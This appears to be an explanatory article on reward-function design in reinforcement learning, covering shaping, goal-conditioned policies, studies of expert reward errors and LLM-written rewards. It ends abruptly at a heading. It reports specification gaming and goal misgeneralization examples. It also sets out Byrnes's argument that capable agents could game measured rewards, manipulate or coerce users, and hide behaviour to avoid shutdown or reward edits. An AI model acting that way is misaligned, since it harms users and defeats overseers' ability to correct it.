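# Reward-function design as a human bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and whether goal-conditioned policies reduce it

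## Rewards, goals and policies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which changes in response. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers use the method to control robots, choose advertisements for web pages, play games and train language models. Unlike supervised learning, the more familiar kind, in which a person labels each training example with the correct answer, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to know the correct action at each moment, but someone has to decide what counts as doing well. That decision usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that sets the reward for each step, and a person usually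 writes it.

Writing a good reward function takes expertise and repeated attempts. Designers can avoid some of this work by training an agent that takes a goal as an input, such as the position where an object should end up, so that the same agent can be used for many tasks.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a block from a table and put it in a bin. The state describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, whether the gripper is open, and where the block and the bin are. An action is a small motor command, such as "move the gripper one centimetre to the left" or "close the gripper". The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and in current systems a neural network computes it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the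 arm's starting pose until the attempt ends.

This picture assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant to its situation. A real arm with one camera may lose sight of the block behind its own gripper and then have to work from a history of images. The simpler assumption of full observability is enough for most of what follows.

Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from time t as

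Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Say the arm grips the block on the first step, carries it over on the second and drops it in the bin on the third, for rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Had the arm taken one step longer, the return would have been 0.9³, or about 0.73, so discounting favours the quicker route.

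The designer also has to choose the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so an arm that needs three steps to earn a reward gains nothing from the first two. Values close to 1 give more weight to later rewards. By Murphy's rule of thumb, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

Many algorithms learn the policy indirectly. They first estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state, and then favor actions that lead to high-value states.

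All this rests on the "reward hypothesis", which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton (2004). The hypothesis is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal or purpose. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists, and someone still has to find it.

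### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious reward function for the arm gives 1 when the block is in the bin and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, meaning that it marks only success. It matches what the designer wants, but an untrained agent almost never receives it. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If success took ten correct moves in a row, with six directions to choose from each time, random movement would succeed about once in 60 million tries. A real task has many routes to success, but it also takes many more than ten steps. Until the first success, every attempt earns 0, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one action to another.

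A dense reward also scores progress towards the goal. Here the designer might use minus the distance from the block to the bin, in centimetres. If the block is 50 cm away after the first step, 30 cm after the second and in the bin after the third, the return with γ = 0.9 is −50 − 27 + 0 = −77. If the block stayed 50 cm away for all three steps, the return would be −135.5. Any movement of the block towards the bin raises the reward, so learning can start long before the first success.

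But minimising distance to the bin is slightly different from putting the block in it. Suppose the bin has high sides, and the reward is minus the distance in centimetres to the centre of its floor. An arm that pushes the block across the table will leave it against the outside of the bin, say 10 cm from the centre, and every route in first moves it further away. Suppose also that lifting it over the rim keeps it about 20 cm away for eight steps, after which it lies inside and the reward stays at 0. With no time limit and γ = 0.9, holding the block against the outer wall gives a return of −100 and lifting it in gives about −114, so the optimal policy leaves the block outside. With γ = 0.99, the returns are −1,000 and about −155, so lifting it in is much better. A designer could easily miss this dependence on γ when choosing "minus the distance to the bin" as the reward.

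In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) attributes a large class of such errors to confusing means with ends. The two are easy to separate in chess. A player values the queen only as a means to winning, so a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else states the objective completely. In messier tasks, people tend to give some reward to states that usually lead to good results, and Van Roy shows that even a very small reward of this kind can be too much. The example in the notes has three states in a loop. The agent receives 0 while it waits in the first state, −1 for passing through the second and a large positive reward in the third, after which it goes back to waiting.

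If the prize is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that keeps going round earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the second state leads to the prize, scores it at +1 instead of −1. Going round then earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the second state permanently earns 1 per step, so training will favour staying. By the original reward, that agent earns −1 at every step, the worst result possible in the example. Designers routinely add such progress terms, a practice known as reward shaping, because agents often learn nothing from the sparse reward alone.

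### Policies that take a goal as input

Both of these reward functions apply to only one bin. To have the arm put the block on a shelf instead, someone has to write another reward function and train again. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), takes a goal g alongside the current state, so one network can pursue many goals. For the arm, g might be the coordinates where the block should end up, which differ between the bin and the shelf. The reward function then reduces to one template for every task. In Murphy's version, the reward is 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise.

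The idea predates the neural networks now used to implement it. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for an agent whose goal changes over time. A companion paper from the same year, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets out the definitions and gives a delivery robot with changing destinations as the typical case. The method has no reward function. It keeps a table of values DG(s, a, g), each an estimate of how many steps the agent will need to get from situation s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts optimally from then on. If s is already the goal, the entry is 0. Otherwise it is 1, for the current step, plus the lowest entry for that goal in the next situation, averaged over the situations to which the action might lead. The agent then picks the action with the smallest value for its current situation and goal.

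Each step from s to the next situation gives information about the world regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing, so Kaelbling's algorithm can learn efficiently by updating the entries for all goals after every step. Hindsight relabelling, a later technique, uses the same fact by treating a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along. Kaelbling reports that, with these all-goals updates, DG-learning learned to handle changing goals with about a tenth of the data needed by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. The evidence comes from synthetic domains, though, and the table grows quickly because it needs an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. A world with 10,000 situations and four actions takes 400 million entries.

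In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network. Their function V(s, g) estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. Neighbouring goals tend to call for similar behaviour, as do neighbouring states, so the network can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that were absent from its training. In one experiment, on a small grid with lava squares that kill the agent, they trained the network on a random half of the possible goals and got useful estimates for the other half. In another, the training goals all lay in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could also reach goals in the fourth. Both experiments trained the network on correct values, which is much easier than learning by trial and error, but the paper also includes versions that learn from rewards alone.

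Schaul and colleagues used a reward, whereas Kaelbling did not. Their reward is 1 on entering the goal state and 0 otherwise. In a deterministic environment, an agent that reaches the goal in n steps gets a return of γⁿ⁻¹, which is largest when n is smallest, so in that case both methods search for the shortest path. Neither requires a person to write a new formula for each task. Someone must still choose the goals, and Schaul and colleagues wrote that they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from".

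The template also does not work on a physical arm as it stands. Positions are continuous, so a block will almost never come to rest at exactly the coordinates in g. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) states formally that with continuous goals and a stochastic environment, a reward for an exact match is almost surely zero. The designer therefore needs a success test, a rule that decides whether a state counts as having reached the goal, such as "the block's centre is within 3 cm of the target".

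The designer also needs a goal space, the set of things that can serve as goals. If a goal is a complete state, then asking for the block to be in the bin also means specifying the angle of every joint in the arm, even though those angles don't matter. Using only the block's position avoids this, but a person has to decide which part of the state matters. Goals can also be sentences. Murphy describes a dense reward for this case, in which a model trained on images and text converts the camera picture and the sentence into two lists of numbers, and the reward measures how similar the lists are. The success test is then inside the model, where it is much harder to inspect than a distance in centimetres.

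### A wrong objective, or a right one wrongly learned

An agent that does something its designer did not want may have had a faulty objective. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. DeepMind (2020), which had collected around 60 examples, describes one in which the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is difficult, the agent turned it upside down, which also raises the bottom face. A comment on a LessWrong copy of the post, *Specification gaming*, corrects the details (the agent got a fixed bonus for grasping the brick while its bottom face was more than 3 cm up). The flaw is the same under either description, because the reward used height as a proxy for stacking and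 there was an easier way to raise the bottom face.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot, although following was not itself rewarded. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It still steered competently round the obstacles, but it kept collecting negative rewards, even though its past rewards were among its inputs.

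This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training objective was right. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as an ordinary breakdown because the agent was no longer acting competently. "Goal" here describes what the behaviour achieves, and the definition does not require the agent to represent a goal or desire to reach it.

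Scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward function distinguishes the two failures. Overturning the block scores well, while following the wrong bot scores badly. A better reward function would therefore fix the Lego agent but would not help the bot-following agent, whose reward function was already correct. The block-and-bin arm could fail in either way. If its reward is based on distance, it may hold the block against the outside of the bin. If its reward function is correct but the bin always stood on the left during training, it may learn to carry blocks to the left and keep doing so after someone moves the bin.

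Goal-conditioned policies can also fail in both ways. A loose success test can accept states that nobody wanted, and a network that takes g as an input may still learn to rely on something else that correlated with g in training. For the arm, a person has to choose the contents of the state, the available actions, the episode length, the value of γ and the reward function. Switching to goals replaces the task-specific reward function with a goal space, a success test and a choice of which goals to practise on. Whether this reduces the human work depends on which of these inputs a person must supply for training, and on whether the reward function was harder to get right than the inputs that replace it.

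## How experts write reward functions by hand, and how often they get them wrong

Engineers usually write a reward function as a weighted sum. They list what matters in the task, find a way to measure each item at every step, and multiply each measurement by a weight that reflects its importance. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, collect several published examples from research on self-driving cars. In one example, which has four terms, a car travelling at v km/h, within an allowed range of 40 to 80, earns (v − 40)/40 per step. It also gains 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and loses 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision.

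The weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another, and they are easy to get wrong. At 60 km/h, the speed term adds 0.5 to the reward at each step, so twenty steps of ordinary driving offset the penalty for a crash.

Designers mostly find such problems by training an agent and watching it. In Knox's outline of the process, the designer writes a candidate reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and checks the behaviour. If the behaviour is wrong, the designer changes the reward function and trains again. For example, the designer might increase the collision penalty if a car crashes too often, then raise the reward for speed if the car stays still. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

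The formula has to both define the task and give an untrained agent enough feedback to learn from. A change that speeds up learning can also change which behaviour scores best, and the designer may not notice, because the early results improve.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping doesn't have to distort the task. If an agent must cross a grid to a goal square as quickly as possible, with no discounting, a reward of −1 per step until it arrives matches the task exactly, because the return is minus the travel time. Knox contrasts this with a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step. Under this seemingly helpful reward, an agent can step back and forth without ever arriving and collect 1 on every second move.

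The flaw is that moving away costs nothing. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, removes it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential, so the agent loses whatever it gained by approaching the goal if it then retreats.

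Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, set out the proof for the discounted case, with episodes that never end. The shaping terms add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

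The arm that moves a block to a bin illustrates the cancellation. Let the potential be minus the block's distance from the bin in centimetres, with γ = 0.9. If the block goes from 50 cm to 30 cm to 0, the shaping terms are 0.9 × (−30) + 50 = 23 and then 30, for a discounted total of 23 + 0.9 × 30 = 50. If the arm first wastes a step with the block still at 50 cm, the terms are 5, 23 and 30, and the discounted total is still 5 + 20.7 + 24.3 = 50. The two attempts therefore differ only in the discounted reward for success, which is larger for the faster one.

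The same change also fixes the case where the arm held the block against the outside of the bin. With raw distance as the reward and γ = 0.9, holding it there scored better than lifting it over the rim. If the designer instead gives 1 for success and adds distance only as a potential, both policies collect 10 from the shaping terms when they start 10 cm away. The policy that lifts the block also collects the discounted success reward of about 0.43.

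The guarantee requires the γ in the formula to be the same one that defines the return. If an episode stops after T steps, a leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent ended up, so designers normally set the potential of final states to zero. Muslimani and colleagues also show that the method preserves the ranking only between behaviours with the same distribution of starting states. Knox remarks that people often overlook the method's assumptions. The method also preserves the ranking given by the original reward function even if that function is wrong.

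### Four numbers on a small grid

Booth and colleagues tested how well experts write rewards on a task small enough for a computer to check every answer. They adapted the task, called Hungry-Thirsty, from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps it moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

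The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or sated and thirsty or not. Giving 1 to both sated states and 0 to both hungry ones is correct, since the total reward is then the number of sated steps. But a designer might reason that the agent has to drink before it can eat, so being hungry but not thirsty deserves some credit. To see what can go wrong, suppose the designer gives 1.0 for sated, 0.8 for hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for hungry and thirsty, and that food and water are six steps apart.

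An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step never eats. It is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it earns about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per step. An agent that does the task properly walks six steps to the food, earning 0.8 on each, then eats until it gets thirsty, earning 1.0 per step for an average of ten steps. It then walks six steps back, earning 0, and drinks, earning 0.8. Its total is 15.6 over 23 steps, or 0.68 per step. This figure is too high, because on 47% of trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn round. Including those trips lowers the average to about 0.60.

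The best policy under this reward function is therefore to drink forever. That policy scores zero on the real measure, while the agent that goes for food is sated about a third of the time. Cutting the middle score from 0.8 to 0.5 fixes the function for this layout, because drinking then earns 0.45 per step and going for food earns about 0.5. But if the food is sixteen steps from the water, the longest distance on the larger grid, going for food earns only about 0.31 and drinking is again the better policy.

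Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for this task. Almost everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple sparse one. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions had a best policy that performed as well as the correct one. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. The reward had to work for every layout, so the other 53% (16 people) had written reward functions that did not encode the task.

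Most of the errors came from treating rewards as a ranking of states. In the recordings, 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned scores to match. One gave −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1.0 for neither. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, and with these scores that sum is largest if it stays at the water. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Van Roy's three-state loop contains the same mistake, a reward for a useful intermediate state that the agent can collect indefinitely.

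Participants counted as experts if they had passed a course with in-depth coverage of reinforcement learning, and seven of the 30 were undergraduates. People with more time might well have caught some of the errors. But the participants had an exact statement of the objective and only four numbers to choose, and most real tasks offer neither advantage.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even a correct reward function can work badly with a different learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats an alternative under the conditions used to tune it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of conditions. To test for this, they retrained agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least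 for the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's discarded function produced about 28 sated steps per training episode, compared with about 0.2 for the function they submitted.

The 68% is a broad measure of overfitting, because one algorithm out of three was enough to count. A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed sated, and repeated this with different settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which control how far each experience changes the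 agent's estimates.

Some of that disagreement may be noise, since each score averaged only ten training runs, so the researchers reran extreme cases 1,000 times. One function, which gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, produced about 6 sated steps per episode with γ = 0.99 and about 47 with γ = 0.8. A designer using γ = 0.8 would have had good reason to keep this function, but a colleague who reused it with γ = 0.99 would have gotten poor results without knowing why. The effect also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair if the reward function was tuned on one of them.

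### Driving rewards under which crashing beats parking

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for similar faults in published work. They reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents, studied ten of them in detail, and asked the researchers for missing information. The eight teams that explained how they designed their reward function had all tuned a weighted sum by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

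One of their tests needs no training. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which any sensible person would prefer. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return because they rewarded the progress before the collision more than they penalized the collision.

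The other two passed this test but failed a stricter one, which measures how often a car can crash before it would score better by staying parked. One gave 1 for getting across a junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Leaving aside the small penalty per step, a car that crashed once in eleven attempts would break even with one that never moved. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

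Such small penalties can help early in training, because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash brings a large penalty it may learn to stay still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. That requires the designer to have written down the true value separately, and teams rarely did. Thirteen of the 19 papers included shaping terms, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lane. A penalty for changing lane discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight papers with shaping that the researchers studied in detail separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

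Trial and error catches some faults. Knox and colleagues found no driving agent that had discovered a blatantly catastrophic loophole, and they think this may be because designers see such behaviour and adjust the reward until it stops. Trial and error works less well for errors that don't show up in the trained agent's behaviour, either because the agent isn't yet good enough to exploit them or because the test conditions don't trigger them.

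### Checking a reward function against human preferences

The comparison of the crashed and parked cars extends naturally to a score. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank several examples of behaviour and then check how many pairs the reward function puts in the same order. They call the result the trajectory alignment coefficient, a trajectory being the record of one episode. It is a version of Kendall's tau:

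σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. These four options form six pairs, and the ranking by return matches people's preferences on five and differs on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change σ as long as the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

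To test whether the score helps, Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for a domain expert's preferences. Without the score, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the score, and to 95% with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. Choosing between existing reward functions is easier than writing one. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so nobody had to spend time producing it.

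A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real design work. It asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them could see how their weights scored 15 pairs of example landings and which landing in each pair the expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

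Participants who had the score changed their weights 44 times on average, only slightly fewer than the 50 changes made by those without it. The researchers then replaced the manual tuning with a program that fit the eight weights to 148 of the expert's preferences. Agents trained on those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on the weights that people had tuned using the score. Agents trained with the standard Lunar Lander reward function landed on it 100% of the time. The automated version still needed a person to compare 148 pairs of video clips, and someone had already chosen the eight quantities to weigh.

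### Other parts of the environment that people design by hand

These studies show that reward design is difficult, but other parts of the setup may take as much work. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Position* that environment shaping is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning widely in robotics. Their term covers every adjustment people make by hand so that an agent can learn a task in simulation. Besides the reward, people adjust what the agent observes, what its actions control, where episodes start, which goals it practises on and when an episode ends early.

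Park and colleagues took robot tasks from a widely used set of simulations and removed one of these adjustments at a time. The table gives scores for two of the tasks, turning an object in a robot hand and making a humanoid run. Higher scores are better, but the two columns use unrelated scales.

| Training setup | Robot hand | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|
| All adjustments in place | 38,777 | 7,554 |
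| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 |
| Actions set the raw motor forces | 21,530 | 67 |
| Agent observes the raw simulator state | 2,114 | 0 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 |
| Only one starting state | 0 | 5,735 |

The hand learned nothing if any one of its dense reward, early termination or varied starting states was removed. The humanoid managed fairly well on a sparse reward but failed almost completely when it had to work with raw motor forces or the raw simulator state. Reward design was therefore a bottleneck for the hand but mattered less for the humanoid. Some adjustments even did harm, since the hand's score rose to 141,155 when the researchers had it practise on a single goal instead of several.

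The adjustments also interact. Park and colleagues tried improving one part at a time, with the human design as the candidate for each, and found that the search could get stuck at poor combinations that could be fixed only by changing two or more parts together. An automated system that used GPT-4 to write and revise code had the same difficulty. On a walking robot, it matched human engineers when it designed only the reward, scoring 0.986 to their 0.973, but scored 0.196 when it designed both the reward and the observations. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the last score may no longer hold.

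This limits how much work a goal-conditioned policy could save, because someone would still have to design the observations, actions, starting states and stopping rules even if a goal replaced the reward function. But Park and colleagues assume that the true objective is already known and ask what makes it learnable, so their experiments don't measure the risk of stating the wrong objective, a mistake that more than half of the participants in Hungry-Thirsty made.

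### Whether people can keep correcting the reward

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that future agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, and they propose basing rewards on measurements from the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination in response. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human feedback could therefore support a large amount of learning.

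This would spare the user from writing a formula. But the reward would still combine measurements much as the driving rewards do, and the user, instead of the designer, would still have to correct it by watching the agent and making changes.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan to build rewards from measurements would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes accepts that the system could switch between many combinations of measurements, but argues that every one of them would reward some dangerous behaviour.

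In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that feedback would correct such problems as they arose. If a system told to make paperclips began to distress people, it would detect the distress and change what it was optimising. Silver adds that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes agrees that correction works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He argues that it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee that people will switch it off or edit its reward if they dislike what they see. Such an agent would have a reason to hide its behaviour.

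One commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build agents that capable, because an agent that games its training objective doesn't learn the skills they want. Byrnes replied that developers can train away flagrant lying and cheating with the feedback they already have. That would make agents more useful but wouldn't correct misbehaviour that nobody detects.

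In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Knox and colleagues similarly found that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure exists. Byrnes thinks this neglect is dangerous because a tiny change to the reward can completely change what an agent does. For example, a game-playing program that gets 1 for losing and −1 for winning will learn to lose as skilfully as it would otherwise have learned to win.

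The case for treating reward design as a major factor is weaker where Byrnes compares people with machines. The post notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Commenters replied that a new driver already has years of experience of the world and uses roads that engineers have spent a century adapting to human abilities. One thought these advantages explained more of the gap than any difference in reward functions. But this objection is about how fast people learn, and doesn't address Byrnes's separate claim that the reward largely determines what a powerful agent will try to do.

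Byrnes doesn't offer a reward function that would solve the problem, and *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, explains why one is hard to find. Almost all existing reward functions depend only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. If a designer uses such a function to penalise lying, it can apply the penalty only when the lie is detected. In practice it penalises getting caught, which an agent can avoid by telling the truth or by lying more carefully.

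## Reward functions written by language models

Most practitioners design reward functions by trial and error, and a language model can do much of this work. The model writes a reward function as code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Unlike goal-conditioned policies, this approach still requires a task-specific reward function, but a person no longer has to write it.

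The search involves two different scores. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, which inspired many later systems, look for

R* = argmax_R F(A(R))

Here R is a candidate reward function written by the language model, and A(R) is the policy that training on R produces. The fitness function F, which has to come from another source, scores that policy. For the arm that puts a block in a bin, F could be the share of attempts that end with the block inside, while R might combine the block's distance from the bin, its height and the firmness of the grip. Any R is acceptable if training on it produces a policy with a high F.

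### One round of Eureka

Eureka starts with a written description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any reward code removed. This code shows the language model which quantities a reward function can use, such as the positions of the gripper and the object. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes one actual round on a task in which a simulated robot arm must press a button.

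The language model wrote eight candidate reward functions, and all eight passed an automatic check for coding errors. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a separate policy on each candidate for a million steps. The policy trained on A succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on H never did. Eureka kept A and gave the language model a record of how the values of A's terms, such as those for reaching the button and pressing it, had changed during training. The model used this record to write a revision, A′. A full search in these experiments had five rounds of eight candidates, so it trained 40 policies.

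Feedback on each term of the reward helps the language model locate a fault. If the reaching term rises quickly while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm has probably learned to hover beside the button, and the model can give pressing more weight. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the overall task score, the average normalised result on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

The gap between 89% and 0% is not unusual. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a grid task in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions from the same language model, but only 0.3 points across repeated training runs. Some of the functions used the environment's interface incorrectly. Others gave so much reward for intermediate steps that the agent could keep collecting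 it without finishing the task, the same mistake that human experts made in Hungry-Thirsty. On another grid task, where the agent had to avoid lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with the plain sparse reward and 38% with a reward function that the model had written in one attempt, although results varied widely between runs.

Revision helped in several cases, raising success from 31% to 87% on a task with a locked room and a corridor. But the revising model had also received a list of common faults, while the model given one attempt had not. Wang and colleagues then gave both versions the same list and compared them on two tasks with three language models. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the original gain may have come from the list.

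Eureka's 2023 results were the first sign that this kind of search could compete with experts. Using GPT-4, it matched or beat the benchmarks' original reward functions, written by reinforcement learning researchers, on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned for the human-written functions, but Eureka could try 80 candidates in each of five searches per task, and it chose among them using the same score used for the comparison.

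Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human-written reward function, and the resulting functions beat both the human-written function and those from ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

### Replacing the score with a judge

Supervised methods, such as Eureka, rank their candidate reward functions by the benchmark's score. In the experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, this score still depended heavily on human reward design. It was a success flag on ten of the 21 tasks and the return under the reference reward, the reward function someone had already written for the benchmark, on the other 11. The language model never saw the reference reward, but the search used it to select the best candidates. An engineer with a new task may have no such reward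 function.

Unsupervised methods never use the benchmark's score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RDA, that instead uses scores from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. The VLM splits an instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with one term for each subtask. After training, it examines recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score, then revises both the list of subtasks and the code.

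In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. An early policy moved the box to the target by leaning the robot's torso against it. The VLM scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5, with feedback that hand contact was weak. RDA then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the robot gets no reward for moving the box, whereas multiplying by the average, 0.4, would still give it some.

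From early in the search, the policy reached the target every time, while its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds. Eureka's policy for this task threw the package and had a rating of 0.28.

RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions across four humanoid tasks, compared with 0.47 for Eureka. The gap was smaller on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, where RDA averaged 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. RDA succeeded slightly less often than Eureka on the humanoid tasks, and in the published version Lee and colleagues say their main contribution is better alignment with instructions. The evidence for better alignment is limited because the ratings came from GPT-4.1, a different VLM from the one that guided the search, based on videos of the policies. Ratings from the two VLMs were consistent, but people might rate the policies differently.

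### Six methods under the same conditions

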